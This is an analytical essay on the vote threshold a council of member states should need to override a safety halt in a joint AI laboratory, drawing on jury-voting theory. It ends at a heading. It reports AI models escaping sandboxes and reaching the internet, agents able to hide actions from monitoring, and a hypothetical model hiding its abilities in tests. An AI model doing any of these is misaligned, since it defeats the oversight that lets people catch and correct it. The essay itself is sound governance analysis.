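# Vote thresholds for overriding a safety halt in a joint AI laboratory

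## What would the council be voting on, and what can go wrong?

A joint laboratory is an AI development project that several states own and govern together. Its governing body is a council, where the member states vote on budgets, appointments and the direction of the work. The laboratory also has a safety authority, an internal body of specialists that can order a halt. A halt is a binding order, made on safety grounds, to stop an activity such as a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) or a deployment. The halted state is the member whose project the halt stops, or which has a particular interest in that project.

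Most halts should end when the engineers make the repair the authority asked for and the authority withdraws its order. The hard case is when the authority wants the halt to continue and some members do not. A council decision to lift the halt anyway is an override, and the number or share of votes it needs is the threshold. A low threshold can let a bare majority in a hurry overrule the specialists, while a very high one can let a single government keep the laboratory idle for its own reasons.

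A treaty could also give the council no override and make the safety authority's decisions final. But the authority's specialists can be wrong, and they can gradually come to demand a standard of proof that no project could meet. States that pay for a laboratory seem unlikely to give up every means of correcting the authority. If some override has to exist, the remaining questions are how hard it should be to use and whose votes should count.

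### Existing and planned laboratories

No joint laboratory for advanced AI is running as of December 2026. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December. The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), describes a plan to pool public computing capacity and private investment to create a laboratory. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, the venture has initial funding of over €1 billion and should begin operating in the second quarter of 2027.

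Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* reports that the states are preparing a consortium to hold their computing capacity and be the shareholder of a non-profit company. The company will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. An assembly of the consortium's members would be the obvious place for a council of the kind described above. The consortium is still in preparation, so its founders have time to decide who may stop a training run and who may restart it.

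### What the published designs provide

None of the best-known designs for an international AI project specifies how many votes are needed to lift a halt against the safety body's advice, though some come close to addressing the question.

Many proposals borrow their name from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes several meanings of "CERN for AI": a body that supplies computing power to any large AI research project, a laboratory that trains frontier models (the most capable of their day), or one that studies how to understand and control AI systems. A halt at a body that only supplies computing power means withdrawing it from one user, while a halt at a frontier laboratory stops the work its members joined for.

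Copying CERN's voting rule would make a safety halt easy to override, though calling a laboratory a "CERN for AI" does not commit its designers to that rule. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article, describes a CERN Council in which each member state has one vote and a simple majority is enough for most decisions. A Scientific Policy Committee assesses scientific merit and makes recommendations. If an AI laboratory adopted this arrangement and treated an override as an ordinary decision, just over half the members could restart a halted run.

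*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a much more drastic arrangement, in which MAGIC would be the only institution in the world permitted to build advanced AI. Its signatories would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power everywhere else. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for systems that outperform people at most valuable work. MAGIC's researchers would start with models about as capable as existing ones, try to prove them safe, and only then slowly expand their capabilities. If they couldn't prove the models safe, MAGIC would stop building and wait for new evidence and breakthroughs before restarting.

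Hausenloy and colleagues set a condition for lifting the halt, but do not specify who judges whether the new evidence is good enough, whether member states vote on it, or by what majority. *Taking control* (2023), which outlines the same institution, raises the prospect of democratic oversight for the whole world, but that depends on these missing rules. Because the monopoly leaves no lawful competitor, members have less reason to rush a restart. However, a member that blocks a restart holds up all frontier development, not just one laboratory's share of it, so its vote is worth more to the others.

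The most detailed procedure was designed for a single government. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a scenario in which the United States directly controls AGI development. Any member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent risk could stop a training run at once through a designated contact. The project would keep this contact away from the model in case the model could manipulate people. The staff member might then have to justify the stop to internal compliance and risk teams within the hour, and to the board and a senior official within several more hours. The President could also order a stop. If nobody resolves the concern at a lower level, the board decides whether to resume training or extend the pause.

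Before training resumes, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that continuing does not pose intolerable risks. The board would also vote at fixed checkpoints, such as before a training run begins and before staff start using a new model internally, and each step would need a supermajority. More generally, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests simple majorities for lower-risk, reversible decisions and supermajorities for consequential ones that may be irreversible, and gives resuming training after a pause as an example of a decision that might need a supermajority.

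This is the closest that any of these designs comes to an override threshold, and it gives no figure. The board also differs from a council of states. Its members would be technical experts, and Hastings-Woodhouse wants to confine their jurisdiction to technical safety as far as possible. A majority rule that works for experts judging a safety case may work much less well for ministers who are also negotiating over money and sites.

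*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that puts states above a safety body. The treaty, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, would restrict AI development worldwide without creating a joint laboratory. If monitoring of a permitted training run revealed worrying capabilities or behaviour, a Coalition Technical Body could order a pause "until it deems it safe" to proceed. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, sits above this body. The council needs consensus for any proactive decision, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions.

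The articles on the council and on training contain no separate rule for lifting a pause. Read literally, the general veto covers a pause order like any other decision, so one government acting alone could cancel it. That would be very weak protection for a halt. It would also take less agreement to resume a paused run than to start one, since the same draft requires inspectors from both countries to approve every monitored training run before it starts.

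Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat. Its list of major decisions needing a two-thirds majority includes deployment but not the lifting of a safety halt. The leadership of every founding member would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. Forethought, a research organisation, intends the switches to guard against the United States taking over the project, but a founding member that lost a vote on overriding a halt might also be able to use them to stop the machines.

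### The training pauses of 2026

No joint laboratory has yet halted anything, so the closest evidence on what a halt involves comes from companies. In August 2026 OpenAI paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again stopped training its most capable models.

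The September pause lasted eleven days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 1 October OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and internal inference (running its models inside the company). A halt can therefore cover the daily use of a laboratory's existing systems as well as the training of new ones. During the pause OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and misconfigured services that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI patched the software and tightened its network restrictions before resuming work.

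On that account, the restart addressed the reason for the stop. But OpenAI was judging its own repairs, and neither the Tribune nor The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) mentions anyone else whose consent it needed. The company disclosed the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. The day before, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

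Under a company's own safety policy, the developer can decide both when to stop and which reasons justify continuing. Hastings-Woodhouse discussed one such policy, Anthropic's, in 2025. An earlier version implied a commitment to pause if the company could not produce evidence that a model was safe. The policy also allowed Anthropic to lower its own required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A joint laboratory would need a vote threshold only because it would divide these powers between the safety authority and the council.

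The OpenAI pauses also suggest that a council might have to vote quickly and often, although two cases at one company are weak evidence. A council whose delegates needed a month to obtain instructions from their capitals would have missed the whole eleven-day episode. The second pause came so soon after the first that members of a joint laboratory might vote on halts repeatedly, remembering who had helped whom the last time.

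### What happens when a vote fails

An override vote can fail, or it can never be held because no member asks for it or the chair keeps it off the agenda. The default is what happens in either case. Unless stated otherwise, the default here is that the halt stays in place.

Whether a halt continues or lapses by default matters as much as the vote threshold. If it continues by default, those who want to restart must find enough votes, and absences and abstentions help keep the machines off. For example, if an override takes six votes out of nine, four members can keep the halt in place by not voting. But if the halt lapses after thirty days unless six members vote to renew it, the same four can end it by not voting.

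Some published designs already include defaults that expire in this way. In the treaty by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can tighten or loosen certain limits immediately when delay would pose a security risk, but the change expires after thirty days unless the council approves it. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) outlines a convention under which the United States would pause frontier development for one month once AI crossed agreed thresholds, and would convene other countries during the pause to draft treaties. When a pause has a fixed term, those who want to continue development need only wait for it to end. Hastings-Woodhouse's emergency procedure mixes the two defaults awkwardly. Longer pauses need approval from increasingly senior people, which suggests that a pause ends if they do nothing, yet resuming may need a supermajority of the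 board. If the board split evenly, it is not clear which provision would apply.

The argument for letting the halt stand is that the council can lift it the following week if keeping it was a mistake, but may get no chance to correct a mistaken decision to lift it. This is a good argument but not a conclusive one, because delay also does harm. If less careful developers outside the laboratory keep working during the halt, the laboratory may never fully catch up.

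### Frivolous overrides and hostage-taking

An override is frivolous if it doesn't address the safety reasons for the halt. Suppose the safety authority stops a training run because the model has begun to hide some of its abilities during tests. A rival company then announces a new product, and within two days the council votes to restart because its members think they can't wait. Nobody has explained the test results or changed the training.

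Whether an override is frivolous depends on the council's reasons, not on the outcome. A council that studies the tests, hears the authority and concludes in good faith that the authority has misread them has not acted frivolously, even if it later turns out to be wrong. A reckless restart is frivolous even if it ends well. Competition is the difficult case, because a member may sincerely believe that a long halt would give the lead to a more careless developer and leave everyone in greater danger. That is an argument about safety, but it does not address the defect in the halted model, so an override on that ground alone still counts as frivolous. Some readers will find this too strict, but a looser rule would be worse, since almost any impatient government could make the same argument.

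Hostage-taking means withholding a needed vote to obtain something unrelated to the safety grounds of the halt. Suppose the engineers have repaired the fault and outside reviewers have confirmed the repair, but the safety authority insists on a further test that nobody yet knows how to run. Five members are ready to lift the halt, and the rule requires six. A sixth government agrees with them about the evidence, but says it will vote for the restart only once the others promise to build the next data centre on its territory.

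A member that refuses to vote for a restart because it doubts the repair is using the rule as intended. Its refusal can be hard to distinguish from an abuse of the rule, because a government holding out for a data centre also has a strong incentive to cite safety.

How much a holdout can demand depends on how much the others lose with each day of delay. For a rough sense of scale, Libnanews reports that EFAI's seven governments are considering contributing 100 million hours of computing a year on graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models. That is about 274,000 hours a day. A halt of all this capacity for as long as OpenAI's in September would leave some three million hours unused, unless the staff found other work for the machines.

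Letting the safety authority lift its own halts would remove much of the opportunity for hostage-taking, because fewer restarts would need a vote. A holdout would have leverage only when the authority was mistaken, overcautious or slow. If the council had to approve every restart, a holdout could demand concessions even for restarts that the authority supported. However, giving the authority this power may also tempt governments to put pressure on it.

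### A council of nine

The comparisons here assume a council of nine member states with one vote each. Thresholds are counted out of all nine votes, so an absence or an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Real laboratories may well give more votes to members that pay more, but equal votes make it easier to see the effect of the threshold alone.

On a nine-member council, a simple majority is five votes and unanimity is nine. A qualified majority is any threshold above a simple majority but short of unanimity, such as two-thirds or three-quarters. A double majority requires two conditions to be met, for example that a majority of members vote in favor and that those members provide a majority of the funding. Exclusion keeps an interested state out of the vote, and the rule must then say whether that state still counts in the total used to calculate the threshold.

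The blocking group is the smallest set of members that can prevent an override by withholding their votes. If the council has *n* members and an override needs *q* votes, the blocking group has *n* − *q* + 1 members, because the remaining members can cast only *q* − 1 votes, one short of the threshold.

| Votes needed, out of nine | Rule | Blocking group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Simple majority | 5 |
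| 6 | Two-thirds | 4 |
| 7 | Three-quarters, rounded up | 3 |
| 8 | All but one | 2 |
| 9 | Unanimity | 1 |

Each vote added to the threshold takes one member off the blocking group. A frivolous override then needs the support of one more government, and hostage-taking needs one fewer. With equal votes and a single count, no choice of *q* makes both abuses harder at once. Under the same formula, the veto in Scher and colleagues' treaty has an odd result if read literally. With two members and one vote needed to cancel a pause, the blocking group is two, so the pause survives only if both governments want it.

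The size of the blocking group overstates how many governments must act in bad faith to stop an override. Some members may vote against a restart because they sincerely doubt that it is safe. If *h* members have such doubts, the number who must withhold their votes in bad faith falls to *n* − *q* + 1 − *h*. Under a two-thirds rule four members can block an override, but when three of them have sincere doubts, any one of the other six can demand concessions in exchange for its vote.

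## How high should the threshold be if members vote on the evidence?

Suppose for now that all nine members want to lift the halt if it is a mistake and keep it if it is warranted, and that they disagree only because the evidence is hard to interpret. An override vote is then a way to combine nine opinions about a fact, a problem the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet studied in 1785.

*Are two better than one* gives the simplest form of Condorcet's jury theorem. If people vote independently between two options, and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer by majority vote. For example, if nine members are each right 70% of the time, a simple majority is right about 90% of the time.

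The theorem alone doesn't settle the threshold for an override. It treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad, but restarting a dangerous training run could do far more harm than leaving a safe one idle. It also treats the two answers as equally likely at the outset, but the safety authority's specialists presumably had some reason to order the halt.

### From the costs of error to a number of votes

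The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush looked for the best voting rule for people who share a goal but differ in how well they judge the way to reach it, in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). One of their examples is a firm run by the heads of its production, marketing and personnel departments. Their later paper, *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (1984), allows for one answer being more likely from the start and one mistake being worse than the other, as a vote on a halt requires.

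Let *p* be each member's chance of judging correctly whether the halt is warranted, and let π be the probability that it is warranted before the members have judged it. If four in five of the authority's past halts turned out to be warranted, for example, the council might take π to be 0.8. Let *C* be the harm from a wrong restart divided by the harm from leaving a mistaken halt in place, so that *C* = 10 means a wrong restart does ten times as much harm.

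Before the vote, the odds that the halt is warranted are π/(1 − π). A member is *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely to vote yes, meaning to lift the halt, when the halt is a mistake as when it is warranted. Each yes vote therefore divides the odds by that amount, and each no vote multiplies them by it. A yes and a no cancel out, so only the margin between them counts. With *k* yes votes out of *n*, the margin is 2*k* − *n*. Restarting is the better choice when the probability that the halt is a mistake exceeds *C* times the probability that it is warranted, which happens when

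(*p*/(1 − *p*))^(2*k* − *n*) > *C* × π/(1 − π).

The product on the right is the burden of proof that the yes votes have to overcome. Taking natural logarithms of both sides and solving for *k* gives the threshold:

*k* > *n*/2 + [ln(π/(1 − π)) + ln *C*] / (2 ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))).

Nitzan and Paroush express the same rule as a share of the group instead of a number of votes.

With *p* = 0.7, each vote shifts the odds by a factor of 7/3, or about 2.3. A 5–4 vote to lift the halt shifts them by a factor of 2.3, a 6–3 vote by 12.7, a 7–2 vote by 69, an 8–1 vote by 377 and a 9–0 vote by 2,050. If the halt is equally likely to be warranted or mistaken and both errors are equally bad, the burden of proof is 1 and five votes are enough. If a wrong restart is ten times as bad as a needless halt (*C* = 10), the burden is 10 and the council needs six votes. If the halt also has an 80% chance of being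 warranted, the starting odds are four to one, the burden is 40 and the threshold rises to seven. Raising *C* to 100 gives a burden of 400, slightly more than an 8–1 vote can overcome, so all nine members would have to agree.

| π | *C* | Burden of proof | Votes if *p* = 0.6 | Votes if *p* = 0.7 | Votes if *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
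| 0.8 | 10 | 40 | no override | 7 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 400 | no override | 9 | 7 |

Better judges justify a lower threshold because each of their votes is stronger evidence. At *p* = 0.8, a single vote shifts the odds by a factor of 4, so a 7–2 majority shifts them by a factor of 1,024, well over the 400 required. At *p* = 0.7, the same majority shifts them by a factor of only 69.

If the voters are weak judges, even nine yes votes may be too little evidence to override a halt. Nitzan and Paroush prove that beyond a certain point a decision-maker should not consult the panel at all. Suppose the safety authority is right about 95% of its halts, and the council's delegates, who have no technical staff, are right 55% of the time. Nine yes votes would multiply the odds that the halt is wrong by about six, but the odds start at nineteen to one that it is right. The halt should then stand however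 the council votes, even if wrongly lifting a halt is no worse than wrongly keeping one. This is a reason either to give governments the means to judge a halt properly or not to give them an override.

### What each threshold costs in mistakes

Nobody knows *p*, π or *C* for a laboratory that doesn't exist yet, so the formula is more useful for working out what founders would have to believe to justify a given threshold than for choosing one. The table below shows those beliefs for nine independent members with *p* = 0.7, along with how often each rule would produce each mistake.

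| Votes needed | Burden of proof that justifies it | Warranted halts lifted | Mistaken halts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 to 2.3 | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | 2.3 to 12.7 | 2.5% | 27% |
| 7 | 12.7 to 69 | 0.4% | 54% |
| 8 | 69 to 377 | 0.04% | 80% |
| 9 | 377 to 2,050 | 0.002% | 96% |

A seven-vote rule would almost never lift a warranted halt, but it would keep more than half of the mistaken ones. It can still be the best available rule. With a burden of 40, requiring six votes instead of seven would raise the average harm from the council's errors by about 80%, while requiring eight would raise it by about 16%. But this comparison depends on where the burden falls in the range. With a burden of 15, setting the threshold one vote too high would do more harm than setting it one vote too low.

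The unanimity result is sensitive to small changes in one assumption. The calculated minimum is 8.04 votes if a wrong restart is 100 times as bad as a mistaken halt, but eight votes would be enough if it were 94 times as bad. Nobody could estimate that ratio closely enough to distinguish 94 from 100.

The number of votes needed above one half is the same for a council of any size. With *p* = 0.7, π = 0.8 and *C* = 10, it is about 2.2 votes. A council of seven, the number of states that launched EFAI, would need six votes, or 86%, while a council of 27 would need 16, or 59%. A treaty that fixes a percentage would therefore become stricter than the evidence requires as members joined, provided that the new members judged as accurately and independently as the old ones. *Are qualified majority rules special?* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) studies how the best majority varies with the group's size,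 its members' ability and their initial bias towards the status quo.

The appropriate *C* also depends on what the authority has stopped. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests supermajorities for consequential decisions that may be irreversible, which amounts to giving them a higher *C*. A public release of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can't be undone, whereas staff can stop a training run again if they notice a problem in time. One threshold for every kind of halt would therefore be too low for some and too high for others.

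So far *p* has been the same whether the halt is warranted or mistaken. That seems optimistic, because governments paying for idle machines may be eager to restart. *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (1997), by Ruth Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, derives the best rule for a more general yes-or-no choice. Suppose this eagerness means members recognise a mistaken halt 90% of the time but a warranted one only 60% of the time. A yes vote then multiplies the odds that the halt is mistaken by 2.25, while a no vote divides them by 6. With π = 0.5 and *C* = 10, the council would need eight yes votes to override the halt, compared with six if members were right 75% of the time in both cases.

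### Members who rely on the same data

The calculations assume that members err independently. This is probably the least realistic assumption for a joint laboratory, because the safety authority runs the tests and most delegates would read the same report.

Suppose the nine governments take their advice from three technical institutes, each serving three of them, and members always vote as their institute recommends. The council then has only three judgements, each counted three times. A 9–0 vote multiplies the odds by 12.7, whereas nine independent votes would multiply them by 2,050. With a burden of proof of 10, the council would need all nine votes instead of the six it would need if votes were independent. With a burden of 40, no result would justify a restart. *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* identifies the best rule for some patterns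 in which members' judgements are wholly interdependent.

A flaw in the shared data is worse, because more votes can't correct it. Suppose a model hides some of its abilities during tests, and there is a 5% chance that the tests would make a dangerous model look exactly like a safe one. No matter how many members vote yes, their votes can't shift the odds by more than a factor of 20, because a dangerous model would produce the same reassuring results one time in twenty. If the burden is 40, the council shouldn't override on those tests at all. If the burden is 10, it could, but it would need seven votes instead of six.

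Another problem is that members may copy one another. Marginal Revolution's *Informative jury disagreement* (2025) quotes a paper by Roy Baharad on juries where this may happen. The stronger the consensus, the more likely it is that jurors copied one another, so beyond some point further votes to convict add almost nothing. A dissenting vote is direct evidence of innocence, but it also shows that the jurors were not simply following each other, which makes the votes to convict more credible. So an 8–1 vote to lift a halt could be better evidence for lifting it than a 9–0 vote.

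Raising the threshold is a poor remedy for any of this. It would do more good to let members send their own specialists to examine the model, or to commission tests from evaluators who do not work for the authority. Members could also record their judgements before hearing the others'. These measures make the votes more independent. In the example of the three institutes, if the votes were truly independent, the required number would fall from nine to six.

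### Why a member might vote against its own doubts

Even members who judge independently may have a reason to vote against their own judgment. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed this in *Convicting the Innocent* for juries that must be unanimous, and their argument also applies to an override that needs all nine votes.

Suppose that *p* = 0.7, the starting odds are even and the two possible errors are equally bad. If a member has studied the evidence and thinks the halt is warranted, its vote changes the outcome only if the other eight all vote yes, because a single no from any of them would keep the halt in place anyway. If the other eight vote as they judge, its vote therefore matters only when eight readings of the evidence favour a restart and its own is the only one against. An 8–1 split multiplies the odds in favour of a restart by 377, so the member should conclude that it has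 probably misread the evidence, and vote yes.

If the other members reason in the same way, their yes votes no longer reveal what they think. In the resulting equilibrium, where no member would gain by changing its own behaviour, members who think the halt is warranted still vote yes 77% of the time in this example. The council lifts 20% of warranted halts and keeps 48% of mistaken ones. Under a simple majority with everyone voting as they judge, both figures are 10%. Unanimity therefore leads to more errors of both kinds, although it was supposed to stop the council from lifting warranted halts.

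Feddersen and Pesendorfer also found that the chance of convicting an innocent defendant may increase as the jury grows. In this example, the share of warranted halts lifted under unanimity would rise from 20% towards 23% as the council grew. Under unanimity, the chance of this error never approaches zero, however large the group, a result that *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* calls the Jury Paradox.

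How much this matters depends on the burden of proof, *C*. If *C* is 10 instead of 1, doubting members vote yes about 35% of the time. Unanimity then lifts 0.4% of warranted halts and keeps 86% of mistaken ones, while a six-vote rule lifts 2.5% and keeps 27%. If *C* is 400, members have no incentive to vote against their doubts, because an 8–1 split is not enough evidence for a restart.

Members have no reason to vote against their own judgement when the threshold fits the burden of proof. Under a seven-vote rule with a burden of 40, a doubting member's vote decides the outcome only when six others vote yes and two vote no. Adding its own doubt makes the split 6–3, which multiplies the odds by only 12.7, well short of 40, so it should vote no. Members start to vote strategically, against their own judgement, when the rule demands more agreement than they think the evidence requires.

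This limits how much founders can protect people outside the laboratory by setting a high threshold. An accident could harm countries with no seat on the council, and founders who took that harm into account might choose *C* = 100 and require nine votes. But if the governments that later sit on the council care mainly about their own losses and act as though *C* were 10, their burden of proof is 40. A doubting member in the situation described above would then find the 8–1 split convincing and vote yes. People outside the laboratory would lose some of the extra protection, although every vote would still comply with the treaty.

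### Do people really vote this way?

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory in the laboratory. Their subjects made a jury-like decision, and each had private information that pointed towards one answer or the other. The experimenters varied the group size (three or six), whether a conviction took a majority or a unanimous vote, and whether the group deliberated before voting.

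Under unanimity, many subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. But the theory also implied that wrongful convictions under unanimity would become more common as the group grew from three to six, and in the experiment they fell from 19% to 3%.

The two findings are compatible because differences in how each member votes compound when all must agree. In the nine-member example, if doubting members voted yes half the time instead of 77% of the time, the share of warranted halts lifted would drop from 20% to 2%. Unanimity could therefore be fairly safe again if real voters reason strategically, but somewhat less than the theory assumes. It would still be inefficient, because the council in that example would keep 77% of mistaken halts.

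The experiment used groups of at most six people playing for small stakes, whereas a government delegation has instructions, lawyers and a record to defend. A delegation might take more care than a student would to work out when its vote is decisive, or it might refuse to vote for a restart it could later be blamed for. Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, reports that Feddersen later studied how ethically minded voters might change such models. The experiment is better evidence that people sometimes vote against their own information than of how often a council would err.

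Holding the decisive vote may also affect people in ways the theory leaves out. Davenport and Winet (2022), in *Pivotal voting*, find that the opportunity to tip a group's decision skews how people vote. They describe a jury that needs ten votes for a verdict, where nine jurors favour conviction, two favour acquittal and one has yet to vote. On a council that needs six votes, the last delegate to vote would be in a similar position if five had already said yes. With simultaneous ballots, no delegate would know they held the decisive vote. The incentive that Feddersen and Pesendorfer identified would remain, because it does not depend on seeing the other votes. A roll call wouldn't remove it either, since Dekel and Piccione showed in 2000 that the same predictions hold when people vote in sequence, as *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* notes.

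### Discussion before the vote

The jury model also leaves out discussion, which is most of what juries and councils do. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 1997, final version 2000) adds limited communication among jurors and the possibility of a mistrial, both features of real trials. With either addition, Coughlan identified conditions under which jurors do best by voting sincerely. Under those conditions, unanimity performs better than any other rule, both in avoiding errors and in how the jurors themselves value the outcome.

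Communication helps because members no longer have to guess what the others know. Suppose the council holds an informal straw poll before the binding vote. If all nine members report their readings honestly and agree on the burden of proof, they will also agree on what the combined evidence supports. If the poll is 7–2 for a restart and the burden is 40, the two doubters should accept that a restart is justified and vote for it. The formal threshold then makes little difference, because the binding vote will be unanimous, whether for or against a restart.

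Honest reporting is much harder to sustain if members disagree about the burden. Suppose state A would restart at a burden of 10, state B insists on 40, and the binding vote must be unanimous. Six members, including B, read the evidence as favouring a restart, and three, including A, read it as opposing one. That 6–3 split satisfies A but not B. If A falsely reports in the straw poll that it reads the evidence as favourable, the split looks like 7–2 and B votes yes. A therefore has a reason to lie about the evidence, since it sincerely thinks restarting is right.

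States with different commercial stakes in a halted project would probably differ in this way. In *Consistency and Communication in Committees*, Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013) say that Coughlan's own work contains an impossibility result for such groups. They reach a more hopeful answer by changing the model to capture whether pieces of evidence are consistent with each other. Their model may suit a safety review, where delegates can discuss logs and test results as well as announce a conclusion, and where a false report risks contradicting someone else's data.

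The mistrial argument applies less easily to override votes. When a jury needs unanimity to acquit as well as to convict, one juror's vote can be decisive whether the others all favor conviction or all favor acquittal, so jurors have more reason to vote for what they believe. An override vote has no equivalent of a mistrial if the halt stays in place by default. A treaty could create one, for instance by requiring further tests and a fresh ballot after a divided vote, though each extra round would delay the laboratory's work.

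Requiring unanimity may not even produce the discussion that Coughlan's defence relies on. Feddersen told Chen that unanimity seemed to promote discussion less well than some people had thought. Requiring members to exchange evidence in writing before any override vote would be safer than expecting the threshold to make them do so.

### Majority rule with a veto

Under unanimity, a no vote both reports a member's doubts about the restart and blocks it. A member with mild doubts can't express them without blocking the restart, so it may hide them.

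Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018), in *Get rid of unanimity rule*, propose separating a no vote from a veto. Each member can vote yes, vote no or cast a veto, and a proposal passes if it wins the required majority and nobody vetoes it. A member that merely doubts the proposal can vote no without blocking it, while one that would be harmed by it can still veto it. They show that majority rules with this veto power are Pareto superior to the unanimity rules in common use: they leave some members better off and none worse off.

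One possible rule for the council of nine would end the halt if at least six members voted yes and none used its veto. With *p* = 0.7, π = 0.5 and *C* = 10, members with the same aim would vote according to their own judgment and not use the veto, so the results would match those of an ordinary six-vote rule. The average loss from error would be about 40% lower than under unanimity with strategic voting, almost entirely because the council would leave far fewer mistaken halts in place.

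In a column for the World Economic Forum (2015), Bouton and colleagues report that their laboratory experiments strongly support a closely related rule, unanimity with constructive abstention, under which a member can withhold support without blocking the proposal. Diplomats may find this version more familiar. NATO, the South American trade bloc Mercosur and, on most sensitive topics, the Council of the European Union still decide by unanimity or consensus, according to Mapping Ignorance's *Majority with veto rule versus unanimity* (2018).

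The theory only partly fits a safety override. In *Get Rid of Unanimity*, the working-paper version, the group's goal is to change the status quo if and only if the change is a Pareto improvement. A justified restart might not meet that condition, because one member could lose commercially even if the model is safe. A restart might also suit all nine governments but endanger people in countries that have no vote. The veto lets council members protect themselves, but it protects outsiders only if a member chooses to use it on their behalf.

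The case for the veto rule therefore depends on what the founders would otherwise adopt. Mapping Ignorance suggests that bodies now using unanimity should meet little resistance in moving to a veto rule, which makes sense because every member keeps the power to block. If the founding states of a joint laboratory insist on unanimity, the veto rule would be an easy improvement. If they are willing to accept six or seven votes, adding a veto would give each government a power it would not otherwise have, and an opportunity for hostage-taking.

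## Is a simple majority enough, or should an override need two-thirds or more?

Governments disagree over interests as well as evidence. They have money in particular projects, allies whose support they need on other votes, and ministers who have promised results by a certain date. If members also vote according to these interests, the threshold both combines nine opinions about a model and determines which governments can get their way against the others.

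### The case for five votes

On a council of nine, a simple majority rule makes it very difficult for governments to block a restart in order to extract concessions, because blocking takes five of them. It also lets the council correct a mistaken halt sooner, because a delegation that wants to lift the halt needs to persuade only four others.

Another argument for a lower threshold is accountability. Most of the governments on the council would probably pay for the laboratory and answer to voters, while the safety authority's specialists do neither. Suppose the rule requires seven of nine votes and six governments believe the authority has made a mistake. The halt continues because three governments will not vote to lift it, and the other six have no remedy.

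*The Case for Israel's Judicial Reform*, an essay in *Hashiloach* by a former clerk at Israel's Supreme Court, objects that requiring a special majority in a parliament or court gives each opponent of a measure more than one vote. It cites Alexander Hamilton's warning in Federalist 22 that such a rule looks like a cure but does harm, because it lets a minority overrule the majority.

The argument is weaker for a safety halt. The essay argues that disputes over rights are mostly about values, on which judges have no special expertise. A halt depends largely on what a model did in tests and why, and specialists know more about that than ministers do. But how much risk to accept for how much benefit is a question of values, and the authority has no better claim to decide it than the governments do.

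### A coalition of five

The main objection to a simple majority is that the same five governments may always vote together, perhaps because they are the largest funders or have agreed to support one another's projects. They could then lift any halt, whatever the other four thought of the evidence.

The table below shows how much a higher threshold would restrain them. It assumes that the five will vote to restart regardless of the evidence, and that the four outsiders judge the halt independently and are each right 70% of the time.

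| Votes needed | Outsiders the coalition must win over | Warranted halts lifted | Mistaken halts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 100% | 0% |
| 6 | 1 of 4 | 76% | 1% |
| 7 | 2 of 4 | 35% | 8% |
| 8 | 3 of 4 | 8% | 35% |
| 9 | 4 of 4 | 1% | 76% |

On a council of nine, a two-thirds threshold requires six votes, only one more than a simple majority. The coalition would get that extra vote for about three in four warranted halts, because at least one of the four outsiders is likely to misread the evidence.

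The coalition's own votes provide no evidence about whether the halt is mistaken, so the council can learn only from the four outsiders' votes. If all four support a restart, the odds that the halt is mistaken rise by a factor of about 30. If only three do, the odds rise by a factor of 5.4. With a burden of proof of 10, a restart would need all nine votes, although six were enough when every member judged independently. With a burden of 40, even a unanimous vote could not justify a restart.

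A coalition may also vote as a bloc in good faith. Suppose its five members follow the judgement of their leading member, who, like everyone else on the council, is right 70% of the time. With a five-vote rule, the council would lift 30% of warranted halts and keep 30% of mistaken ones. With a seven-vote rule, it would lift 10% and keep 36%. Requiring two more votes would prevent most of the dangerous errors and cause few extra needless delays, a better trade-off than if all nine members were independent.

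### Israel's proposed override clause

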